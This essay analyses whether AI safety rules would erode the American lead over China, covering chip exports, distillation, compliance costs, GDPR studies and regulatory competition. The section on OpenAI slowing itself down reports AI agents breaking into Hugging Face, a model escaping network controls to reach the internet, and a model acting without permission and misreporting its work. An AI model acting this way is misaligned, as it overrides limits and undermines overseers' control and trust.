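Late in 2025 Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, reported forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling or new chip sales, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If the US government also let Nvidia sell China advanced chips, it would fall to about two. Alexander argued that sales would mean less new compute for the United States as well as more for China, because every chip that went to China would be one that American companies could not use.

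President Trump took a middle course in December 2025, saying he would allow sales of the H200, an older chip than the B30A that the think tank had warned about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, three million of them would have more than doubled the compute China had at the end of 2025. It is unclear how many Nvidia delivered, but Chinese developers were reportedly struggling to find enough compute in November 2026, which fits small deliveries better than large ones. By then, American policy had turned back towards tighter controls.

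The ratio of 25 to one between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 is near the upper end of the forecasts. It also compares two manufacturers rather than two countries, so it leaves out smuggling and Chinese purchases of foreign chips, and it includes chips that Nvidia sells outside the United States.

Alexander opposes the claim that safety rules would make the US lose the race, so he has a reason to emphasise chips, but his comparison is still useful. If decisions about chip exports can change the American advantage in new compute from 31:1 to 2:1, they matter far more to the race than a requirement to publish a safety policy.

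### How a fast follower keeps up

Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of one to two years. Yet by most tests, the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the leading ones, partly because it costs less to match an existing model than to develop it first.

A follower can avoid many of the leader's failed attempts by reading about the ideas that worked. Sometimes just seeing that something is possible is enough. OpenAI kept most of the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret in September 2024, but the product showed that a model could do much better by working through a problem at length. DeepSeek published its own version, R1, about four months later.

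Open weights spread progress more directly. Tobin writes that when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's open models. Researchers also take their experience with them when they change jobs. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google after many years to lead AI model research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Distillation gives a lagging developer training material that would otherwise be expensive to produce. The developer puts difficult questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model on them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's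 Qwen. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips. Developers first build a model's general abilities in pretraining, which uses enormous amounts of text and compute, and then refine them in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation helps mainly with post-training. Blocking it would therefore first slow updates to existing models, while a shortage of compute would do more to delay new flagship models.

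### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) names the six companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described a grey market of intermediaries that helps these companies get around American companies' restrictions. They called distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. That month Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation.

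China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the accusations as groundless. It called distillation "a common practice" that American companies use too, and accused Washington of "double standards" (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

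Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service, and about how much they gain from it. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

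The number of exchanges is evidence of how hard the companies tried to distil Claude, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. Chris McGuire points out in the CFR discussion that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This suggests that its training data included Claude's answers, but any developer might collect those by accident because they are all over the internet.

Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the new safeguards had slowed both companies. Both still released improved models in November. Distillation has probably shortened China's lag by a useful amount, but developers with little talent or compute of their own could not have built K3 from Claude's answers.

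### When the leader slows down

A country that closely follows the leader in AI depends on the leader's progress, so rules that slow the leader may slow the follower too. Matt Sheehan compares America and China to a speedboat pulling a water-skier. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) uses his analogy to argue that regulation in America would also slow China.

The strength of this effect matters a great deal. The earlier formula, *L*/*s* for a lead of *L* months and a leader that loses a fraction *s* of its speed, assumes that the follower keeps its own pace. Now suppose that the follower loses a fraction *d* of whatever speed the leader loses. The lead then lasts

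*L* / (*s*(1 − *d*)) months.

If a six-month lead lasts three years when only the leader slows down (*d* = 0), it lasts six years when the follower loses half as much speed as the leader (*d* = ½). If the follower loses just as much speed as the leader (*d* = 1), it never catches up.

Nobody has measured *d*, but the two governments' public positions imply very different values. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day of the accusations that "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, *d* is close to one, and there is little danger that American rules would let China take the lead, contrary to what Trump says. If China is as self-reliant as Mao Ning says, *d* is low and the danger is greater. An American official can't easily claim both that China depends on American models and that it would advance just as fast without new ones.

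There are reasons to doubt that *d* is close to one. A follower several months behind can copy the advances the leader has already made, so it can narrow the gap before any slowdown affects it. China also does a lot of original research. Its researchers wrote 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

The rules would also have to slow all the leading American companies. After Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If a single state's law or one company's caution held back only one developer, Chinese companies could learn from the others.

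The type of rule also matters. A cap on American training compute might eventually slow Chinese research too. A rule that delayed a model's release would keep its answers from Chinese developers for a while, but its owner could still use it internally. Such a rule could preserve or even lengthen the American lead in research, though American companies would earn less from the model in the meantime.

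### Countries with few rules

Light regulation alone has not been enough to produce frontier AI developers. India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates require little or nothing of companies that develop general-purpose models, yet none of them has a home-grown company at the frontier. Poleg, using Epoch's data up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute behind frontier models.

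Stanford counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea, which had already passed a general AI law, came third with five. Britain had one, as did France, which is subject to the EU's AI Act. Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates do not appear on the list, although it covers only selected countries. The ranking follows investment more closely than regulation. Japanese AI companies attracted $1.1 billion of private investment in 2025, about 0.4 percent of the American total.

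The United Arab Emirates has state money and cheap energy as well as few rules for developers. Its Falcon model was among the best open-weight models in 2023, but the country has not kept up with the most advanced models since. It also needs American permission to buy advanced chips.

This comparison is only suggestive, because these countries differ in size, wealth, universities and much else. A country may also have few rules because it has no frontier developers to regulate. Most of the rules are recent, too. Europe was behind before the AI Act existed, so its position is weak evidence of how much the Act slows AI development. Light regulation could still help a country that already has the chips and the money. The United States had both, and almost no binding rules on frontier models, while its companies built their lead.

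A fair test of whether regulation slows AI development would compare two countries with similar resources and different rules. Only the United States and China train frontier models on a large scale, and China has both stricter rules on releasing them and far fewer chips, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the rules.

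## How much do rules slow AI developers?

A rule can cost a developer money, delay a release, keep a finished product out of a market, or stop a project from starting. The expense is small for frontier companies, but a delay can hurt them much more, depending on what it holds up.

### What compliance costs at the frontier

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated what the California and New York safety bills would cost AI companies. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test public models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a company doing similar work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, which would make the tests at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost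 more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. Alexander then added another 1 percent for what campaigners may ask for next, such as outside audits and ways to verify where chips are.

If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction *c*, the same budget buys 1/(1 + *c*) as much training. A tenfold lead in compute therefore shrinks to 10/(1 + *c*), which is about 9.8 when *c* is 2 percent.

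Alexander treats a tenfold lead in compute as worth one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same time, rules that raise costs by a fraction *c* set a developer back by log₁₀(1 + *c*) times that period.

| Added cost of training | Tenfold lead becomes | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 2–4 weeks |
| 20% | 8.3-fold | 1–2 months |
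| 100% | 5-fold | 4–7 months |

The percentage lost doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so if the American lead is only sevenfold, a 2 percent burden reduces it to about 6.9-fold. The guess about training costs matters more. If GPT-6 had cost a tenth of Alexander's lower figure, $25 million of tests would have been 1 percent of the total, and an allowance of $250 million would have been 10 percent. Even a 10 percent burden would set the United States back only a few weeks.

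The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that favours stricter rules, gives similar figures for Europe. It estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft of the EU's duties on general-purpose models, adopted by the European Parliament in June 2023. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it allowed €362,500 for five extra staff for about three months at San Francisco salaries, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system (a company's formal procedures for checking its work). The total was 1.34 percent of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, the total rose to only €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of an investment of about €2 billion.

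Those percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. For GPT-4, The Future Society put compliance at 0.22 percent of the investment. Spreading the cost of the hardware over ten such models would raise that to about 1.2 percent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delays and of fixing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

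A law adds little burden where companies already do what it requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by researchers at Oxford, compares the safety measures in a draft of the European code with the published practices of more than a dozen companies. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements of an earlier draft mostly feasible for big companies, though he had other concerns about that draft.

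### What has to wait

Alexander's 1 percent includes an allowance for delay, but the effect of a delay depends on when it happens. A wait before release shortens a country's lead only once if work on the next model continues in the meantime, while a wait before training shortens it with every model. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months, its country is six months ahead, and the rival country keeps its own pace. If the developer can't start training the next model until a month of safety tests is over, each cycle takes seven months instead of six. The developer loses a seventh of its speed, and the lead disappears in three and a half years.

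Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires approval before a developer trains or releases a model, so Alexander's low estimate is reasonable for those two laws. It would be too low for a licensing system that required a regulator to approve every large training run. Alexander accepts that campaigners could eventually win rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China solves its chip shortage. He expects that shortage to last into the 2030s.

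### OpenAI slows itself down

The clearest recent examples of delay in frontier AI development come from a company's own decisions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that work covered by the company's new monitoring system needs about a fifth more compute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

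On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment also rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because of hiring and partly because existing researchers moved from other work.

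That month OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and was less reliable when explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)).

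The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months after that announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got a new model only weeks later than under the October plan. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This doesn't show how much customers lost by not getting GPT-6.1, but OpenAI had kept refining the underlying model, so it didn't have to start again.

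The pauses in training matter more to a race than the cancelled release. Together they lasted 25 days. If every American developer had stopped all its work for that long while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month lead would have shrunk by less than a month. But OpenAI stopped only some of its work, and Anthropic said it saw no need to pause. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 in early November, so the best available American models kept improving while OpenAI was holding a model back.

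These precautions go well beyond what SB 53 requires. If OpenAI's monitoring covered all of a developer's compute, the table above suggests that it would shorten the lead by one to two months, compared with a few days for Alexander's 2 percent. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would therefore cost much more than 1 percent, though OpenAI would already be paying most of that cost.

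### Rules on people who use AI

Alexander worries more about laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024. As he describes it, any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people, such as a school, hospital or employer, would have to assess every year whether the system discriminates, tell the people affected that it was using AI, and let them appeal. A trillion-dollar company can easily absorb a fixed cost for each training run, but Alexander thinks the Colorado act would burden small businesses and non-profits with paperwork and legal risk. Some might never adopt AI, and the suppliers with the best lawyers might win some markets.

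He doesn't estimate this burden, and says it is hard to measure in compute. He also doesn't weigh the value of the appeals, which let people challenge the decision when a computer wrongly turns them down for a job. But his distinction is useful, because a rule like Colorado's barely affects the training of a frontier model and could still slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is where he thinks China has its best chance of winning.

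The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses are the closest European equivalent, and people have argued about their cost since 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a summary of his report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller predicted that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20 percent and cost a smaller company that deployed a high-risk system up to €400,000. Portfolio Adviser quotes him as saying that a business with a turnover of €10 million would lose 40 percent of its profit.

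Mueller took his main numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did with two partners for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected strongly to how he used them. The study had estimated that compliance would add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system at a company that did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that only about 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion, or less if some companies already followed good practice.

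According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller had already said the debate rested on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. He is right. His report put 35 percent of the economy, by value, in high-risk sectors, and using that share instead would give an estimate of about €11 billion. But CEPS pointed out that the Act covers particular applications rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not most other software.

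The two sides are much closer on the cost to a single small company. CEPS put a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The upper figure plus a year's maintenance is about €400,000, which matches Mueller's figure. A Commission official quoted by Tech Monitor called the €400,000 claim false. According to the article on ITIF's website, Commission staff said they left the system out of their own assessment because most companies making AI already had one. A start-up without one would still have to pay for it. An opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, gives a higher range for a company with 50 workers, at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

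Nobody can check these forecasts against experience yet, because the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Much will depend on the technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into specific tasks. *Making digital regulation work* describes interviews with 23 European AI providers about those standards and warns that bad standards could lock companies into costly compliance for years.

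The European Commission now accepts part of the critics' case. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that the accumulation of rules has sometimes harmed competitiveness. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that simplifying the EU's rules on data, cybersecurity and AI could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is a modest sum for an economy of Europe's size. Even if businesses saved it all in one year, it would equal about 0.6 percent of the value added by the EU's information technology sector in 2022.

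### Products that reached Europe late

Several large American companies have launched AI products in Europe months after launching them at home, or left Europe out altogether.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Rules at issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
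| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Around April 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that understand images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Data protection |

The companies' disputes were mainly over laws other than the AI Act, though the Act's critics sometimes cite such cases. Ireland's data protection regulator questioned Google about Bard's privacy safeguards and asked Meta to stop training models on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals.

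The evidence for why the companies waited comes mostly from the companies themselves, which had an interest in blaming laws they wanted to change. Apple Intelligence also launched in American English and gained French, German, Italian and Spanish only when it reached European iPhones, so some of that delay might have happened without those laws.

These delays did little to slow frontier AI development. Google and Meta kept training new models and released them elsewhere while Europeans waited. The dispute over public posts kept recent European posts out of Meta's training data for about a year, but Meta still released a new generation of Llama in that time.

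Restrictions did hurt Europeans who wanted to use the products. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for most of April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment, comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools to get around the block, which probably helps explain why the drop was so brief.

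### Projects that never start

Economists cannot directly count the start-ups that regulation prevents, so they estimate its effect by comparing similar companies that face different rules. The best evidence on digital companies concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has limited how organisations collect and use personal information.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. In the first version of their study, circulated in 2018, the number of European deals each week fell by about 18 percent relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by about 40 percent. That version covered only the first few months of the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. If some investors moved their money to the United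 States, the comparison also overstates Europe's loss, because the move raised the American figures while lowering the European ones.

Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Most apps have few users, so losing a third of them may have mattered less than it sounds. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. The law applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had to rely heavily on the timing of the changes rather than comparing affected apps with unaffected ones.

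Mert Demirer and colleagues had better data, seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 percent less processing. The researchers estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the price of data. Some of this was intended, since lawmakers wanted companies to stop keeping personal data they didn't need.

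A study of AI patents suggests that the law changed the direction of research too. Carl Benedikt Frey, Giorgio Presidente and Pia Andres found that companies with a lot of business in Europe moved towards kinds of AI that need less personal data. They also found that AI patenting fell overall and that established companies gained a stronger position.

The best study of how regulation affects innovation in general looks at French labour rules, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. An innovation that led a firm with 48 employees to hire two more would bring it under those rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023) found that firms just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate, and responded less when demand for their products rose. Fitting an economic model to the data, they estimated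 that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profit and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 percent.

The French rules mostly discouraged small improvements. A firm with a major invention had so much to gain from growth that it crossed the threshold anyway. Similarly, a frontier AI developer hoping to earn hundreds of billions of dollars won't stay small to avoid SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. But thresholds protect new developers, which suffer most from fixed costs. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs, as a share of investment, are 19 times as high for the smallest model it considered as for the largest.

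There is little evidence on the effects of the AI Act itself. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that venture investment in AI in the EU's 27 member states had not risen above its 2021 level by 2025. Venture investment boomed worldwide in 2021 and then fell, and the paper does not test what caused the EU trend. Critics therefore cannot use the trend alone to show that the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, put investors off. The paper also reports that very large deals make up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide, so a few deals in American laboratories can dominate any comparison.

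### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that people blame Europe's digital laws for problems with other causes. Europe's market is divided by language and national law, so a start-up can't expand across it as easily as an American one can across the United States. Its capital markets are shallow, its bankruptcy laws and business culture punish failure, and it attracts fewer talented immigrants. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put the EU's share of venture capital raised worldwide at 5 percent, compared with 52 percent for the United States. Europe also lacked a rival to Google or Amazon long before the GDPR took effect.

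Bradford's argument is convincing as an explanation of why Europe is so far behind, but weaker as a defence of any particular law. Europe's bankruptcy rules and languages didn't change when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so they can't easily explain a fall in investment or new apps right afterwards. Europe could have fallen behind mainly for the reasons Bradford gives and then lost a little more ground because of the GDPR. Repealing the AI Act would remove a cost for some companies, but it wouldn't give them the American supply of capital.

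Some economists argue that rules can even speed up innovation. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed in 1991 that well-designed environmental standards push companies to find better ways of working, and he developed the idea with Claas van der Linde in 1995. According to this view, now known as the Porter hypothesis, good standards set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, and the resulting savings can sometimes exceed the cost of compliance.

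Critics of the idea that regulation can raise profits asked why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but they found no clear increase in patents. Later research has mostly agreed that regulation can encourage innovation in the things it targets, but it is much less clear whether companies end up more profitable.

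In 1974, for example, the US Congress limited how much cardholders had to pay for fraudulent charges on their credit cards. Payment companies then had to bear most of the losses, which helped make fraud detection one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models.

Alexander argues that safety laws could also help the United States keep its lead. SB 53 asks developers to explain how they protect their models' weights, and better security would make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. He also thinks modest rules could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones. He concludes that it is too early to know whether safety laws would shorten or lengthen the American lead. Since he estimates that they would directly shorten it by only a few days, even a small gain in security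 might make up for the loss.

### Which rules slow the frontier

| Kind of rule | Development of frontier models | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents | Very little effect | Very little effect |
| Tests before release, while research continues | A small loss of staff time and compute | New models arrive later |
| Approval before each large training run | Potentially a large and repeated delay | New models arrive later |
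| A cap on training compute | A direct limit | Little effect at first |
| Limits on personal data | Some loss of training data | Withheld products and fewer start-ups |
| Assessments and appeals for users of AI | Little direct effect | Potentially a large effect, especially on small organisations |

The evidence is stronger for some rows of the table than for others. Estimates of disclosure and testing costs agree fairly well. The GDPR studies measure real behaviour, though mostly among companies far smaller than OpenAI. No country has tried a cap on training compute or a licence for each training run, so the effects in those two rows are inferred from how developers work.

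Slower adoption can also eventually slow the development of frontier models. Developers pay for chips partly with money from customers, and investors provide more money when they expect sales to grow. If rules on hospitals, banks and employers kept many of them from buying AI, American laboratories would have less to spend on their next models. A European law has a smaller effect as long as the same companies can sell freely in the United States and Asia.

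## When does competition between states weaken regulation, and when does it strengthen it?

Governments can end up dropping even an inexpensive rule if they compete to have the lightest regulation. Lawyers and economists have argued about this competition for almost a century, mainly over company law, taxes, pollution and labour. They have found that governments often respond to one another's rules, but not always by weakening their own.

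### New Jersey, Delaware and the two races

An American company can register in any state, wherever it has its offices, and that state's law governs how its managers and shareholders deal with one another. In the nineteenth century, states used these laws to keep companies small. New York limited a business corporation's capital to $2 million until 1881 and to $5 million until 1890. New Jersey offered looser terms, and New York businesses began registering there without moving their offices.

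Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, a Supreme Court opinion on a Florida tax on chain stores, described the competition between states to register companies as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". New York abolished its limit on corporate size in 1890. Two years later, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have registered in New Jersey. Even so, 1,336 corporations registered in New Jersey in the first seven months of 1899, with more than $2 billion in authorised capital. In Brandeis's view, the big industrial states still believed in their limits but thought it futile to keep them.

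New Jersey tightened its corporate law in 1913, and Delaware took over much of its incorporation business. By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had registered in Delaware. William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the count in 1974. He argued that Delaware had attracted companies by letting managers profit at shareholders' expense, and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every state.

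Ahdieh (2012) contrasts Cary's "race for the bottom" with a 1977 reply by Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor. Winter argued that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them. This makes it harder for the company to raise money and easier for a rival to buy it, so managers have good reason to incorporate in a state whose law investors like. States that want to attract companies must then improve their laws. Roberta Romano took a similar view in her 1993 book *The Genius of American Corporate Law*.

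In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how competition between towns could benefit residents. In his model, people choose a town by its taxes and services. Families who want good schools move to a town that charges high taxes to fund them, while others choose a town with lower taxes, so each town has to offer services that residents think are worth the taxes. For this to work well, people must be able to move easily and know what each town offers, and a town's choices must not affect its neighbours.

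Competition therefore tends to produce the rules that people who can move want. Tiebout's residents choose services they will use themselves, while Cary's managers choose rules meant to protect other people from them. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, similarly argues that the direction of the race in company law depends mostly on how power is divided inside the company. AI developers are closer to Cary's managers, because they can choose where to work, while catastrophic-risk rules mostly protect people outside the company.

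### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B share an industry worth 8 points a year (the numbers here are invented). If both have strict rules or both have weak ones, each gets half. If only one has weak rules, it takes 3 points of business from the other. Weak rules also cause 2 points of harm in the state that adopts them.

| | B has strict rules | B has weak rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A has strict rules | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
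| A has weak rules | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 points by staying strict and 5 by loosening its rules. If B is weak, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by loosening. A therefore does better by loosening whatever B does, and so does B. Both states end up with 2 points instead of the 4 they would each have had by staying strict, because neither gains business from the other and both suffer the harm.

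Each state gains by loosening its rules because the business at stake (3 points) is worth more than the harm (2 points). If only 1 point of business would move, each state would do better with strict rules, whatever the other did.

Now suppose a strict state keeps out some of the products its neighbour makes under weak rules. Each state's payoff for undercutting the other falls by 2 points, from 5 to 3, and everything else stays the same.

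| | B has strict rules | B has weak rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A has strict rules | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| A has weak rules | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Strict rules are now stable, because a state that abandons them while its neighbour keeps them drops from 4 points to 3. But weak rules are stable too, because a state facing a neighbour with weak rules gets 2 points with weak rules and only 1 with strict ones. The outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. If American politicians wrongly believe that China has no rules, they might loosen their own when both countries could have kept strict rules.

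States also face the same choice year after year. In the first game, if A undercuts B and B responds by permanently weakening its own rules, A gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. The prospect of that loss can keep both states strict if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future.

### What a race to the bottom needs

Four conditions make the downward result likely:

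- **Companies or their investments can move.** A state risks little by regulating a mine, because the ore has to stay where it is.
- **The rules cost enough to matter.** Moving is expensive, and companies also care about workers, suppliers and customers.
- **Some of the harm falls on others.** Suppose weak rules cause 4 points of harm instead of 2. If all of it stays at home, no state will accept it to gain 3 points of business. If half of it crosses the border, each state suffers only 2 points from its own weak rules, and loosening pays again. Both then end up with nothing, because each also suffers 2 points from its neighbour's rules.
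- **No state has a market too large to leave.** A state with many rich customers can apply its rules to everything companies sell there, wherever they are based.

The third condition isn't strictly necessary, because in the first table both states choose weak rules even though all the harm stays within each state's borders. Spillovers still make the race more likely and its result worse.

### How strict rules spread

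In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a mechanism that can strengthen regulation, which he named the California effect. US law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and from 1977 it let other states adopt California's limits. California's market was too large for carmakers to give up. Once they had designed cleaner cars for California, they could sell them elsewhere at little extra cost, and strict rules in other places could hurt competitors that had not yet adapted, so companies that had opposed a rule gained a reason to support its spread.

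The California effect also depended on federal approval. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked that approval for California's newest car rules, though California challenged the revocation in court.

Anu Bradford, whose defence of European digital laws appears above, described a similar process on a global scale in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. She sets out five conditions for it to happen. The market must be too valuable for companies to leave. Its government must want strict rules and have the expertise and power to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to European consumers. Finally, following one standard everywhere must be cheaper or easier for companies than making a separate product for that market.

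If all five conditions hold, companies may apply European rules worldwide even if no other government changes its law. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers around the world. Foreign users may therefore benefit from European rules that their own governments reject. Other governments may then copy the law itself, as Brazil did with much of the GDPR.

### Taxes, pollution and labour

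Corporate tax provides the best evidence for a race to the bottom. The Tax Foundation calculates that the average headline rate worldwide fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to under 24 percent in the early 2020s. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tested whether competition was responsible, using data on 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries' average rate fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this response between countries that let capital move freely, as the theory predicts.

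But corporate tax rates are still well above zero, and revenue from the tax has not collapsed as a share of rich countries' economies. Governments also reduced deductions and exemptions, so companies paid the lower rates on more of their profits. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent, which shows that governments can limit tax competition by agreement. But this agreement may not hold, because in 2025 the other members of the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts.

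Pollution rules affect trade, but there is much less evidence that governments weaken them to compete. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. The industries whose pollution-control costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports. In the 20 industries hit hardest, regulation accounted for more than half of the increase in trade.

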